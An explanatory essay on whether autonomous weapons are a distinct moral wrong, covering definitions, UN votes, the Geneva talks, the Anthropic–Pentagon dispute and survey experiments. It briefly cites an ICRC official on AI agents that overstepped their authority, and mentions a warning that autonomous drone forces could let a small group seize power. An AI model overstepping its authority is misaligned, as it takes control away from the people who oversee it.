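# Is autonomous killing morally different in kind from nuclear and other weapons?

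## What is an autonomous weapon, and what would make one different in kind?

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons are older than the current wave of artificial intelligence. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) gives as perhaps the best-known example the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy brought into service in 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. It searches, tracks and fires without input from the crew during an engagement. So far armed forces have mostly used weapons like this against missiles, aircraft and other plainly military objects, in places with few civilians. Sari expects machine learning and better sensors to allow their use against more kinds of targets and in more kinds of places.

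Many governments, campaigners, religious leaders and philosophers object to that prospect, often because they think a machine should not choose who dies, even if it chooses well. This differs from the standard case against nuclear or chemical weapons, which is about what those weapons do to people. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons, and the Turkish news outlet Anews reported in November 2026 that they had agreed to two more years of talks.

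### What counts as autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention, regardless of the weapon's appearance. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target a person has already picked. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition in its policy.

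The definition does not require AI either. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons because a footstep sets them off and no person chooses the victim, though Sari replies that a mine only reacts, without comparing one thing with another. A weapon can also use AI without being autonomous. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes software that uses AI to highlight objects in a video feed for a human operator but cannot act on what it finds.

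An autonomous weapon needs a target profile, a description such as a heat signature, a shape or a radar emission, which it compares with its sensor data before it attacks. The campaign group Article 36 proposed in *Target profiles* (2020) that governments build their definition of autonomous weapons and their rules for them around this idea. The profile matters because it is the last thing a person contributes before the weapon operates on its own.

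### One attack, step by step

Sari illustrates autonomous target selection with the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to hit.

People do much of the selecting before launch. They decide that enemy radars are worth destroying, load a library of the signals those radars emit, and set the area the weapon will search. The operator who activates it knows what kind of target it will attack and roughly where and, if the planners have done their work, something about which civilians live or travel nearby. But the operator does not know which radar the weapon will strike, exactly when or where, who will be next to it, or whether there will be a radar at all.

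The Harpy then flies over its area, searching for emissions. During the search, the operator learns nothing new about the area, and what they knew at launch may well go out of date. For example, a radar crew can drive into a village, and a family can take shelter beside them.

When the Harpy picks up an emission, it compares the signal with its library and attacks if they match, with no further approval. An ordinary planned strike has no such step. Under NATO's procedure, as Sari describes it, staff check each proposed target against military and legal criteria before adding it to an approved list, and the unit that carries out the attack must then confirm that what it is about to attack is the target on the list. The Harpy replaces that final human check with a comparison of radio signals, so no person has to know at that point that this particular radar is about to be destroyed.

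The operator may find out what the weapon hit only after it strikes. Neil Davison, an ICRC adviser, says in the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user.

Two accounts of who decided to attack that radar seem to contradict each other. The ICRC's 2025 paper insists that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, holds that sensor processing, not a human, determines the object, time and place of the attack. Both are right, because they refer to different choices. A person chose to launch an attack and chose the category of target, but nobody chose this particular radar. When critics speak of a machine "deciding to kill", the phrase can safely mean at most that a person made the general choice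 but not the particular one. It does not require the machine to understand or intend anything.

The gap already causes legal problems. The ICRC argues that only humans can make the legal judgements an attack requires, and that with an autonomous weapon they can make them only before activation. The user must therefore be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, so the ICRC favours tight limits on the targets, area and duration. Sari thinks this advance check is not enough. On his reading, the duty to verify a target concerns the actual person or object under attack, and nobody can finish verifying a target before it has been identified, so some of the checking has to happen after launch. He then asks how much of that checking the machine could do.

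### Drones, decision-support systems and the loop

A weapon is not autonomous just because its operator is far away or because no human controls it at the moment of impact. Most military drones are therefore poor examples of autonomous weapons, though many people picture one when they hear "killer robot". The pilot of a remotely operated drone may sit very far from the battlefield and still watch a particular person through the camera and choose when to fire. No human intervenes after a cruise missile is launched at fixed coordinates, but the missile does not select its target, because a person has already chosen the building.

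Decision-support systems, which propose targets or attacks and leave the approval to a person, are harder to distinguish from autonomous weapons. Israel's Habsora is a widely discussed example. According to reports that Sari cites, it cross-references sources of intelligence, for example to check that a suspect telephone is at a given address, and then alerts an analyst. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe the path from identification to force as direct for an autonomous weapon and indirect for a decision-support system. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can fire at once, while the same error by a decision-support system has no effect until a person acts on it.

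That difference is clear in principle, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that in practice people tend to over-rely on automated advice, and the human can become a passive approver. An officer who clicks "accept" on every proposal within a few seconds has approved each attack, but may not have thought about any of them. This is why many critics ask for "meaningful human control", a disputed standard under which a person must understand, direct and be able to stop a use of force.

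Writers often classify weapons by the human's role in a "loop" of sensing, choosing and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon does nothing until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the weapon can act by itself while a person supervises and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human involvement. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) illustrates the three categories with, respectively, a pistol, a car on cruise control and a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its area.

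The vocabulary is useful but imprecise. *Warfare* itself concedes that the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop is generally one of degree. It is unclear, for example, whether a commander who can switch the sentry gun off counts as a human on its loop. The same entry treats the Phalanx as an out-of-the-loop weapon because no sailor could keep up with it, whereas the ICRC describes ship-defence guns of this type as supervised weapons whose users can cancel an attack. A moral difference in kind, if there is one, fits poorly at a boundary that depends on how many seconds the supervisor has to react. It fits better between weapons that wait for a person to choose the particular target and weapons that do not.

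### Distinction and proportionality

Two rules of war come up constantly in this debate, and both apply to every weapon, autonomous or otherwise.

Distinction is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objects. The ICRC gives the example of soldiers who have taken over ordinary utility trucks. A weapon with a target profile for those trucks could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

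Proportionality is the rule that an attack's expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to its expected military advantage. Suppose a mobile radar moves from an empty field to a spot beside a block of flats. An attack that could have been lawful before the move could now be unlawful, even though the radar's signal has not changed and still matches the target profile.

The ICRC doubts that anyone can write a target profile that captures this sort of context, especially for people, because a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds by surrendering or collapsing. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and limits the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These worries are serious, but they are about a weapon hitting the wrong target or doing too much damage when it hits the right one.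 A person could share all of them without believing that autonomous killing is a special kind of wrong.

### Sorting the objections

An effects-based objection to a weapon is about the harm it does, such as indiscriminate killing or needless suffering, while a process-based objection is about how the decision to kill is made, whatever harm results. Similarly, it is badly wrong for a judge to convict a defendant by tossing a coin, even if the defendant is guilty and the verdict is therefore correct.

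An objection to autonomous weapons is contingent if better technology or rules could remove it. A non-contingent objection would stand even if the machine performed perfectly.

These are separate questions. The worry about the utility trucks is effects-based and appears contingent, since a better sensor might tell the trucks apart. But some effects-based objections are non-contingent. Poison gas that works exactly as intended still causes the suffering that people condemn. Process-based objections also come in both kinds. Some critics fear a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a wrongful killing. This objection is about how the killing came about, but it may be contingent, because a law that made commanders answer for every strike might close the gap. The objection that a human being should never die by the output of a matching procedure is non-contingent, because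 it applies however good the procedure is and whoever is held legally responsible.

"Performed perfectly" has to mean that the results are perfect, with only lawful targets attacked and no excessive harm done. If it also meant that the machine understood what a death is and weighed it as a conscientious person would, even the complaint about matching procedures might no longer apply, because the choice would rest on more than a procedure. *Warfare* mentions machines with something like moral agency as a further, hypothetical category, and notes that none exists.

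Public statements often mix these objections. The ICRC (2026) writes that the loss of human control and judgement in decisions over life and death raises humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns, and it mentions harm to civilians and combatants, escalation of conflicts and difficulties in complying with the law. Harm and escalation are effects. The loss of human judgement may matter because human judgement prevents mistakes, in which case this concern is also about effects and a sufficiently accurate machine would resolve it. Or it may matter because people owe it to one another to exercise judgement before they kill, in which case no improvement in accuracy would resolve it. One way to tell which view a speaker holds is to ask whether they would still object if the machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

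### Different in kind, and worse

To say that autonomous killing is different in kind is to claim that when a weapon, and no person, determines which particular human being dies, the killing involves a wrong that killing with other weapons does not. On this view, the wrong is distinct from the harm done and would remain even if the weapon never made a mistake.

Each part of the claim can fail on its own. The wrong may be a matter of harm after all. It may lie in the process of killing but be contingent, so that good engineering or good law would fix it. Or it may be real but shared with other weapons. The crew that drops a nuclear bomb on a city does not choose the particular people who die there either. If the wrong is that nobody chose this victim, a defender of the claim has to explain why it starts with autonomous weapons and not with much older ones.

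Even if the claim survives all this, it would not show that autonomous killing is worse than killing by other means. A difference in kind concerns what sort of wrong something is, not how serious it is. Secretly reading a friend's diary is a different kind of wrong from driving carelessly and breaking a stranger's leg, but most people would say the careless driving is worse. Likewise, a person could think that an autonomous drone wrongs the one soldier it kills in a way that no bomb could, and still think that destroying a city is far worse. A weapon can also be worse without being different in kind. Someone might hold that autonomous weapons will prove worse than rifles only because they will kill more civilians.

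The two claims also need different evidence. Casualty figures and error rates help show whether autonomous weapons are worse, but they have little bearing on whether the weapons differ in kind, because that claim is meant to hold even if the machine makes no mistakes. A wrong of its own kind could still be outweighed. If autonomous weapons spared enough civilians, a person could accept that each killing involved a special wrong and still, with regret, prefer them to the alternative.

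## Who says machines must not decide to kill, and what have governments agreed?

People who want to ban autonomous weapons usually give more than one reason. They may argue in a single statement that a machine should never choose who dies, that machines make mistakes, and that cheap robotic weapons will lead to more wars. Only the first is an objection of principle, which neither better engineering nor an arms-control deal would resolve.

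### The campaigners

The organised opposition began in 2009, when the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They worried first that a government may go to war more readily if it can send robots and risk fewer of its own soldiers. They also made a claim of principle, that machines should not make the decision to kill people. In the same programme, they called for a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons.

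The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots followed in 2013. It now has more than 300 member organisations, according to *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, a report in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior from just before the Geneva conference of November 2026. Its members give all three kinds of reason. When an earlier conference failed in 2021, Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* quoted the campaigner Richard Moyes, who argued from principle that governments should draw "a moral and legal line" to stop machines from killing people. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the coalition, pointed to unreliability. She told Excélsior that people put up with faulty technology in daily life but that an error on a battlefield can be fatal. The campaign also warns that the weapons are cheap to make and could therefore multiply quickly.

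Practical worries have tended to get more space than objections of principle. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty and Stop Killer Robots in listing the risks: unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability. A good enough machine under good enough laws might avoid all of these. Yet the campaign wants to ban all autonomous weapons that target people, even accurate ones. The reason could be principle or caution, since a campaigner who doubts that governments could ever test such a weapon properly also has reason to want a complete ban.

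### The Secretary-General, the Red Cross and two popes

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, objects on principle, although he has also warned about the danger to peace. In 2018 he said that machines with the power and discretion to take human lives were "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", and that international law should ban them. He has repeated this many times since. In a later version, which the US radio station WZDM reported, he spoke of machines that take lives "without human control" and added that "we cannot delegate life-or-death decisions to machines". In 2025 he told the Security Council, as Stop Killer Robots quoted him to other diplomats, that "humans must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions". The word "always" means that machines should not have this authority however well they perform.

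In October 2023, Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric and UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Human Rights Watch (2023) summarised their appeal, quoting the call to "act now to preserve human control over the use of force". The two leaders called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". In August 2026, The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) carried a more urgent warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

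The ICRC's proposals also rest on reliability. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, but this reason doesn't apply to weapons whose effects they can predict. Laurent Gisel, who heads its unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told Excélsior that regulation had become urgent and pointed to AI agents that had overstepped their authority. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, both because it objects morally to machines deciding to kill and because it has doubts about target profiles for people. If engineers resolved those doubts, it would presumably still want the ban on moral grounds.

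Pope Francis objected on principle. In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, he wrote that autonomous weapons could never be morally responsible subjects, because human moral judgement is more than a collection of algorithms. At the G7 summit that June, he told the heads of government that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". His successor, Leo XIV, put more emphasis on human responsibility. In his peace message for January 2026, he accused political and military leaders of shirking responsibility by delegating decisions about life and death to machines, which he treated as part of a wider drift towards war. Leo's objection of principle and his fear for peace do not depend on how often the weapons make mistakes. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* groups him with the advocates who want governments to act before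 the weapons become too common to regulate.

Some governments have taken the same view. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records that, in the 2023 UN debate, Egypt's representative said an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people. The committee also heard that an algorithm that could work out what is legal still could not work out what is ethical. This is a clear non-contingent objection, since it would apply even to a machine that always followed the law.

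### The case against a treaty

The United States, Russia and Israel are the main opponents of binding rules. The US made its fullest case in two papers it gave to the Geneva talks in 2018. One of them, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that autonomy can spare civilians. For example, a munition can destroy itself if it finds no target, and software can alert a commander to civilians the staff had missed.

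The other American paper, on the relation between people and machines, bears directly on the objection of principle. It says that what matters is that machines help "effectuate the intention of commanders". On this view, a Harpy that destroys an enemy radar has carried out a human decision, because its operator meant to destroy enemy radars. The two sides can agree on how the weapon works and that the operator chose only a category of target. They disagree about whether choosing a category is enough when the target is a human being.

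Russian diplomats said at the same talks in 2019 that highly automated weapons could strike more accurately and so hit fewer civilians by mistake. They accept that people should keep control over such weapons, but they want each state to choose its own form of control. Israeli diplomats have also spoken of humanitarian as well as military advantages.

All three governments also maintain that the existing laws of war are sufficient. Hardly anyone disputes that those laws apply; autonomous weapons "are not operating in a legal vacuum", as Anews puts it. If a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians in the place where a commander means to use it, the rule of distinction already forbids that attack, and a new treaty would add detail and perhaps enforcement. The governments' argument therefore partly answers worries about indiscriminate killing. It does much less to answer Guterres or Francis,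 because an attack could satisfy both distinction and proportionality even if no person chose who died. Anyone who calls existing law sufficient is assuming that this is not wrong, or at least that the law should not address it.

CNA's less lofty explanation is that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop the technology. That may well be true, but it does not make their arguments wrong.

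### What the votes in New York measure

Since 2023 the UN General Assembly has voted every year on a resolution about autonomous weapons, first in its First Committee, where all members deal with disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. The figures below for the 2023 committee vote come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, and those for the 2023 and 2024 Assembly votes come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The 2025 figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from Excélsior.

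| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What the states asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | The same |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the Geneva group's draft elements, with a view to future negotiations |
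| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | The same |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiation of rules |

Support barely changed over three years, even though states were first voting on a request for a report and later on a request for a negotiation. The opposition changed more. In the 2023 committee vote, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted no, and Israel abstained. On 29 October 2026, the five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining. Some of that shift may reflect a harder line in Washington, but the states were also voting on a stronger text. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at a French institute of international relations, told Excélsior that China's ambiguity is calculated, since it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured".

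A government can vote in favour without accepting that machines must not decide to kill. In the 2025 text, the states said they were concerned about an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of weapons to armed groups. A government could share all these concerns and see nothing wrong in principle with a machine selecting a soldier as a target.

Not all 163 states wanted a binding treaty. Around 100 sought binding rules within a short time, according to Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts 76 that had told the Geneva talks by September that they were ready to move to negotiations. The figures differ because they count different commitments, and campaigners naturally quote the largest.

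The October 2026 resolution still had to go to the full Assembly. UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* reported that the Assembly would vote in early December on another text from the same committee, which calls for the elimination of nuclear weapons. That text had passed in the committee with 150 votes for, 7 against and 25 abstentions. Support had been lower still in December 2025, when the United Nations recorded 118 states for, 9 against and 44 abstaining in the Assembly's vote on a resolution on human control over the command of nuclear weapons. Governments abstain for many reasons, and abstaining on that resolution hardly shows that a government wants to let software launch missiles. But the votes suggest that many governments are less willing to back a call for human control when it covers nuclear forces.

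### What governments agreed in Geneva

The serious negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, and a majority vote in the UN General Assembly has little effect there.

From 2023 to September 2026, a group of government experts worked under a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). According to Human Rights Watch, their final text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for many of the cuts made along the way. The final text covers only the laws of war, not international law generally, and it no longer covers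 design and development or mentions predictability, explainability or ethical considerations.

Human Rights Watch is a campaigning organisation, and its view of who spoiled the text is partisan. But if it describes the contents correctly, governments have agreed on human control for a narrower reason than the one Guterres gives, which is that the law cannot be obeyed without it. That reason seems contingent, because it would no longer apply if a machine could one day comply with the law unaided. The ICRC would say that no machine ever could, since only people can make legal judgements. On that reading, the agreed words would require human control however capable machines become, but Russia and the United States need not read them that way.

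The parties then met for their Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The United States had suggested a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and the campaigners wanted a treaty within one year. Russia had started a procedural dispute, which Excélsior describes as an attempt to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the meeting. Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

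The parties agreed to take two more years, until 2028, to produce an instrument. The expert group will draft it and then recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reported. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, explained that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". Other outlets give the verb as "elaborate".

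The new mandate requires the experts to write an instrument, whereas the old one only required them to collect its elements. But the same body must still decide by consensus whether the instrument will bind anyone, which is the hardest question. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but conceded that Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC said that governments had missed an opportunity. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said governments were "pushing the can down the road".

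Thöni expects the coming talks to settle which weapons the laws of war allow states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. A delegation could answer that legal question without taking a view on whether a machine may choose whom to kill. Some national politicians want to go further, and on 30 November every party on the foreign affairs committee of Austria's parliament backed a ban on autonomous weapons, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026).

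### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense had a similar argument with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's contract terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted the company to permit every lawful use.

In a statement published on 26 February 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He offered to work with the department on research to make them more reliable. He added that such weapons need proper oversight and that the necessary safeguards do not yet exist. Newspapers often presented the company's refusal as a moral stand against killer robots, but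 these objections are more limited, since better models and better rules would meet them. His objection to the mass monitoring of citizens was different, as he called it incompatible with democratic values.

Amodei also has a worry that greater accuracy would not resolve. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published the month before, he warned that a huge force of autonomous drones could let a small group seize or hold power, because the group would no longer need soldiers who might refuse an order. More capable drones make that danger worse. But this worry is about who commands the weapons, not whether a machine may select a particular victim.

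The Pentagon did not argue for handing the decision to kill to machines either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He objected to a private company dictating how the armed forces make operational decisions. Both sides said they were not seeking such weapons at the time. They disagreed about who gets to decide and whether "lawful" is a sufficient limit. The second point resembles the dispute in Geneva, as the Pentagon again held that existing law is enough.

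A nuclear attack did come up in the talks, although the parties give conflicting accounts of it. The *Washington Post* reported in February that, according to a defence official, the department's technology chief had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a ballistic missile on its way to the United States. The official said Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. Whoever is right, the scenario is a poor test of whether machines may decide to kill, because the target is a missile with nobody on board, much like those the Phalanx already shoots down. A general might dread having to ring a supplier in an emergency, but someone who thinks machines must never choose which people die could readily approve the interception.

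On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a firm out of defence work. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking out. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the company's challenge. As of that decision, Anthropic could work with other agencies but not on new Pentagon contracts. The cases concerned free speech and procurement law, and neither court had to decide whether a machine may choose whom to kill.

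## Does the public see autonomous killing as a moral line?

Campaigners often claim that the public is on their side. After an international poll was published in January 2019, Rasha Abdul Rahim of Amnesty International said that the states blocking a ban on autonomous weapons were "totally out of step with public opinion" (Common Dreams, *Call for Global Ban as Poll Shows Overwhelming Public Opposition*, 2019). Polls do tend to find more opponents than supporters. But people can oppose autonomous weapons because they expect the weapons to hit the wrong targets, or because they dislike weapons in general, and neither reason is the objection of principle that Guterres and Pope Francis make.

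### What the polls found

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked Americans about fully autonomous weapons, and told them to think of future weapons, not existing drones. According to openDemocracy, 55% were opposed, including nearly 40% who were strongly opposed, and 53% supported the new campaign for a ban. Opposition was strongest on the far left and the far right. It was also concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and members of the armed forces, so it probably does not come from ignorance.

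Americans who supported autonomous weapons mostly wanted to protect their own troops or keep up in a robot arms race, according to Good Authority. Few mentioned foreign civilians, and hardly anyone thought the weapons might reduce war crimes. The US government's 2018 paper for the Geneva talks relied on this kind of humanitarian argument, but that argument does not seem to be why ordinary Americans supported the weapons.

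The best-known international figures come from the polling company Ipsos, which surveyed adults online in 26 countries in December 2018. In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019), 61% opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure. A similar Ipsos survey in January 2017 found 56% opposed. In the 2018 survey, opposition was 78% in Turkey and 74% in South Korea, but half of respondents in India and 41% in Israel were in favour.

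Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at the time, disclosed that the campaign had commissioned the 2018 poll. The campaign's interest in the result is a reason to read the poll carefully, but not to dismiss it. The more serious limitation is that we can't tell from a single question about support or opposition why people answered as they did.

In a later Ipsos poll, from 2020, 66% of the people who opposed autonomous weapons said that delegating lethal decisions to machines would "cross a moral line" (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 2023). If about 61% of all respondents were opposed, as in the earlier poll, then roughly 40% of all respondents were opponents who accepted this reason, which is a large minority. About 53% of opponents also thought that the weapons would be unaccountable. Since many people evidently held both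 views, the poll doesn't show how many would still object if someone could always be held to account.

Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported on a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonpartisan non-profit, in which 48% of Americans opposed developing "AI-enabled weapons" for use in military conflicts and 39% supported it. That phrase could cover much more than autonomous weapons, including software that only suggests targets, so the figure is not comparable with Carpenter's. Opinions changed when respondents considered that another country might be working on such weapons.

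This change weakens the case for treating the 48% as evidence of a moral line, but does not refute it. The question was about development, and a person could want their country to have a weapon that deters a rival and still think using it would be wrong. But an objection that disappears once a rival has the weapon was probably not one of principle. Most people who think it wrong to shoot prisoners, for example, do not change their minds when they hear that the enemy does it.

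### What changes people's minds

Survey experiments can separate people's reasons for a view better than polls can. Researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a story and compare their answers. Because the groups are random, a large difference between their answers must come from the difference between the stories.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz used this method to examine the opposition that Carpenter had found. When he described situations in which autonomous weapons were more militarily useful than the alternatives, opposition fell substantially. Carpenter criticised his article in a blog post. In his reply, Horowitz (2016) praised her survey as path-breaking but maintained that opposition depends on the context and that support rises when the weapons seem more necessary.

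Both findings can be true. People may dislike autonomous weapons when they think about them in isolation, and want them when their own side appears to need them. It is less clear which answer better reflects what they believe. The second takes more information into account. But a moral line matters mainly when there is something to gain by crossing it, so someone who accepts the weapon as soon as it looks useful may be giving in to temptation. Most people would say that lying is wrong, and many would lie in a survey scenario if they gained enough by it, but that would not show that they never thought lying was wrong.

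Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested the difference between process and effects more directly. In June 2022 they gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The force learns of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander must choose between two drones. A human pilot controls one remotely and decides what to hit. A computer program controls the other and, once activated, decides what to hit without further human input. Participants said which drone they would prefer the commander to use.

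Each participant read one of five versions of the story. The control version gave no figures for the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. In the second, data from earlier operations showed that the two drones were equally likely to make this mistake. The third kept the risks equal and added that military officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. In the last two, the piloted drone was more likely to misidentify civilians, somewhat more in one version and much more in the other.

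In the control group, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. Based on the reported odds ratios, about 13% chose it when the risks were equal, about 61% when the piloted drone was modestly more error-prone, and about 66% when it was much more error-prone. Each group contained different people, so the study didn't observe anyone changing their mind. But the researchers produced the very large jump from 13% to 61% just by making the human somewhat worse at telling civilians from insurgents. The further rise to 66% is small enough to be due to chance.

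The equal-risk group gives the best evidence on whether people object to the process itself, because its members read that the machine would make no more mistakes than the pilot. About 87% of them still wanted the pilot, so many people seem to care who makes the decision, apart from how many civilians they expect to die. The other groups suggest that most people care more about civilian deaths than about who decides. People with those priorities can still believe that autonomous killing involves a special wrong, since such a wrong can be outweighed, but they cannot consistently treat the line as absolute.

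The 87% may have other explanations. Some participants may not have believed the figures. In a separate survey, the researchers gave no figures and asked 300 Americans to estimate the risks. On average, respondents put the chance of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Those who thought the risks were roughly equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone, but they may have had other practical worries, such as whether the mission would succeed.

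People also often reject algorithms that outperform humans in fields that don't involve killing. Patients, for example, tend to prefer a human doctor's advice because they doubt that an algorithm can account for their particular circumstances. Part of the resistance to autonomous weapons may therefore come from a general distrust of algorithms rather than a belief about killing. The two are hard to separate, because some philosophers make a similar objection to autonomous killing, that a machine would overlook what is particular about a person.

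Most people in the control group who preferred the piloted drone explained their choice by the risk of mistakes. Some believed, for example, that a person could better tell civilians from "bad guys". Others objected on principle. One wrote that if a drone is killing people, "it needs to be done by human hands", and others said that computers have no compassion.

Telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference to their choice. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought that legal accountability would be harder to establish for an autonomous drone, but people who thought so were no less likely to choose one. The assurance in the story may have been too weak to convince anyone, so the first result doesn't show that people are indifferent to responsibility gaps.

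A month later, the researchers measured concern about human dignity among 836 of the original participants. They asked, for instance, whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, and whether an automated method of execution would violate a prisoner's dignity more seriously. People who scored higher were more likely to have chosen the piloted drone. But this concern, too, seemed to give way when the piloted drone was more likely to hit civilians.

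In the survey of 1,037 people, 41% said it is less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to do it, but 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two deaths. Philosophers usually call this objection the dignity argument, but members of the public may describe what troubles them differently.

All these participants were American, and their imagined enemy was a terrorist group, which might have made them more permissive. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China for *Mind over Metal*, and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries, and the type of enemy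 made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

Opinions about autonomous weapons can still be moral ones. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, distinguish how strongly people see the issue as moral from what concerns them about it, which may be the nature of the weapon or its results. In two American surveys, they found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had mixed reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Someone may be morally certain that civilians must not die by mistake and oppose autonomous weapons for that reason alone, in which case the objection depends on whether the weapons cause such deaths.

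Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka think that campaigners may win support now by warning that autonomous weapons are unreliable, but could lose it if the weapons became more accurate than people. They suggest combining those warnings with the argument that autonomous killing is wrong in principle.

### Agreement in principle, tolerance in practice

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the broadest recent comparison. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries for the study in early 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Some were not lethal, such as recommending evacuation routes, while others involved identifying targets for air strikes or suggesting ways to attack. The most autonomous was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human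 intervention.

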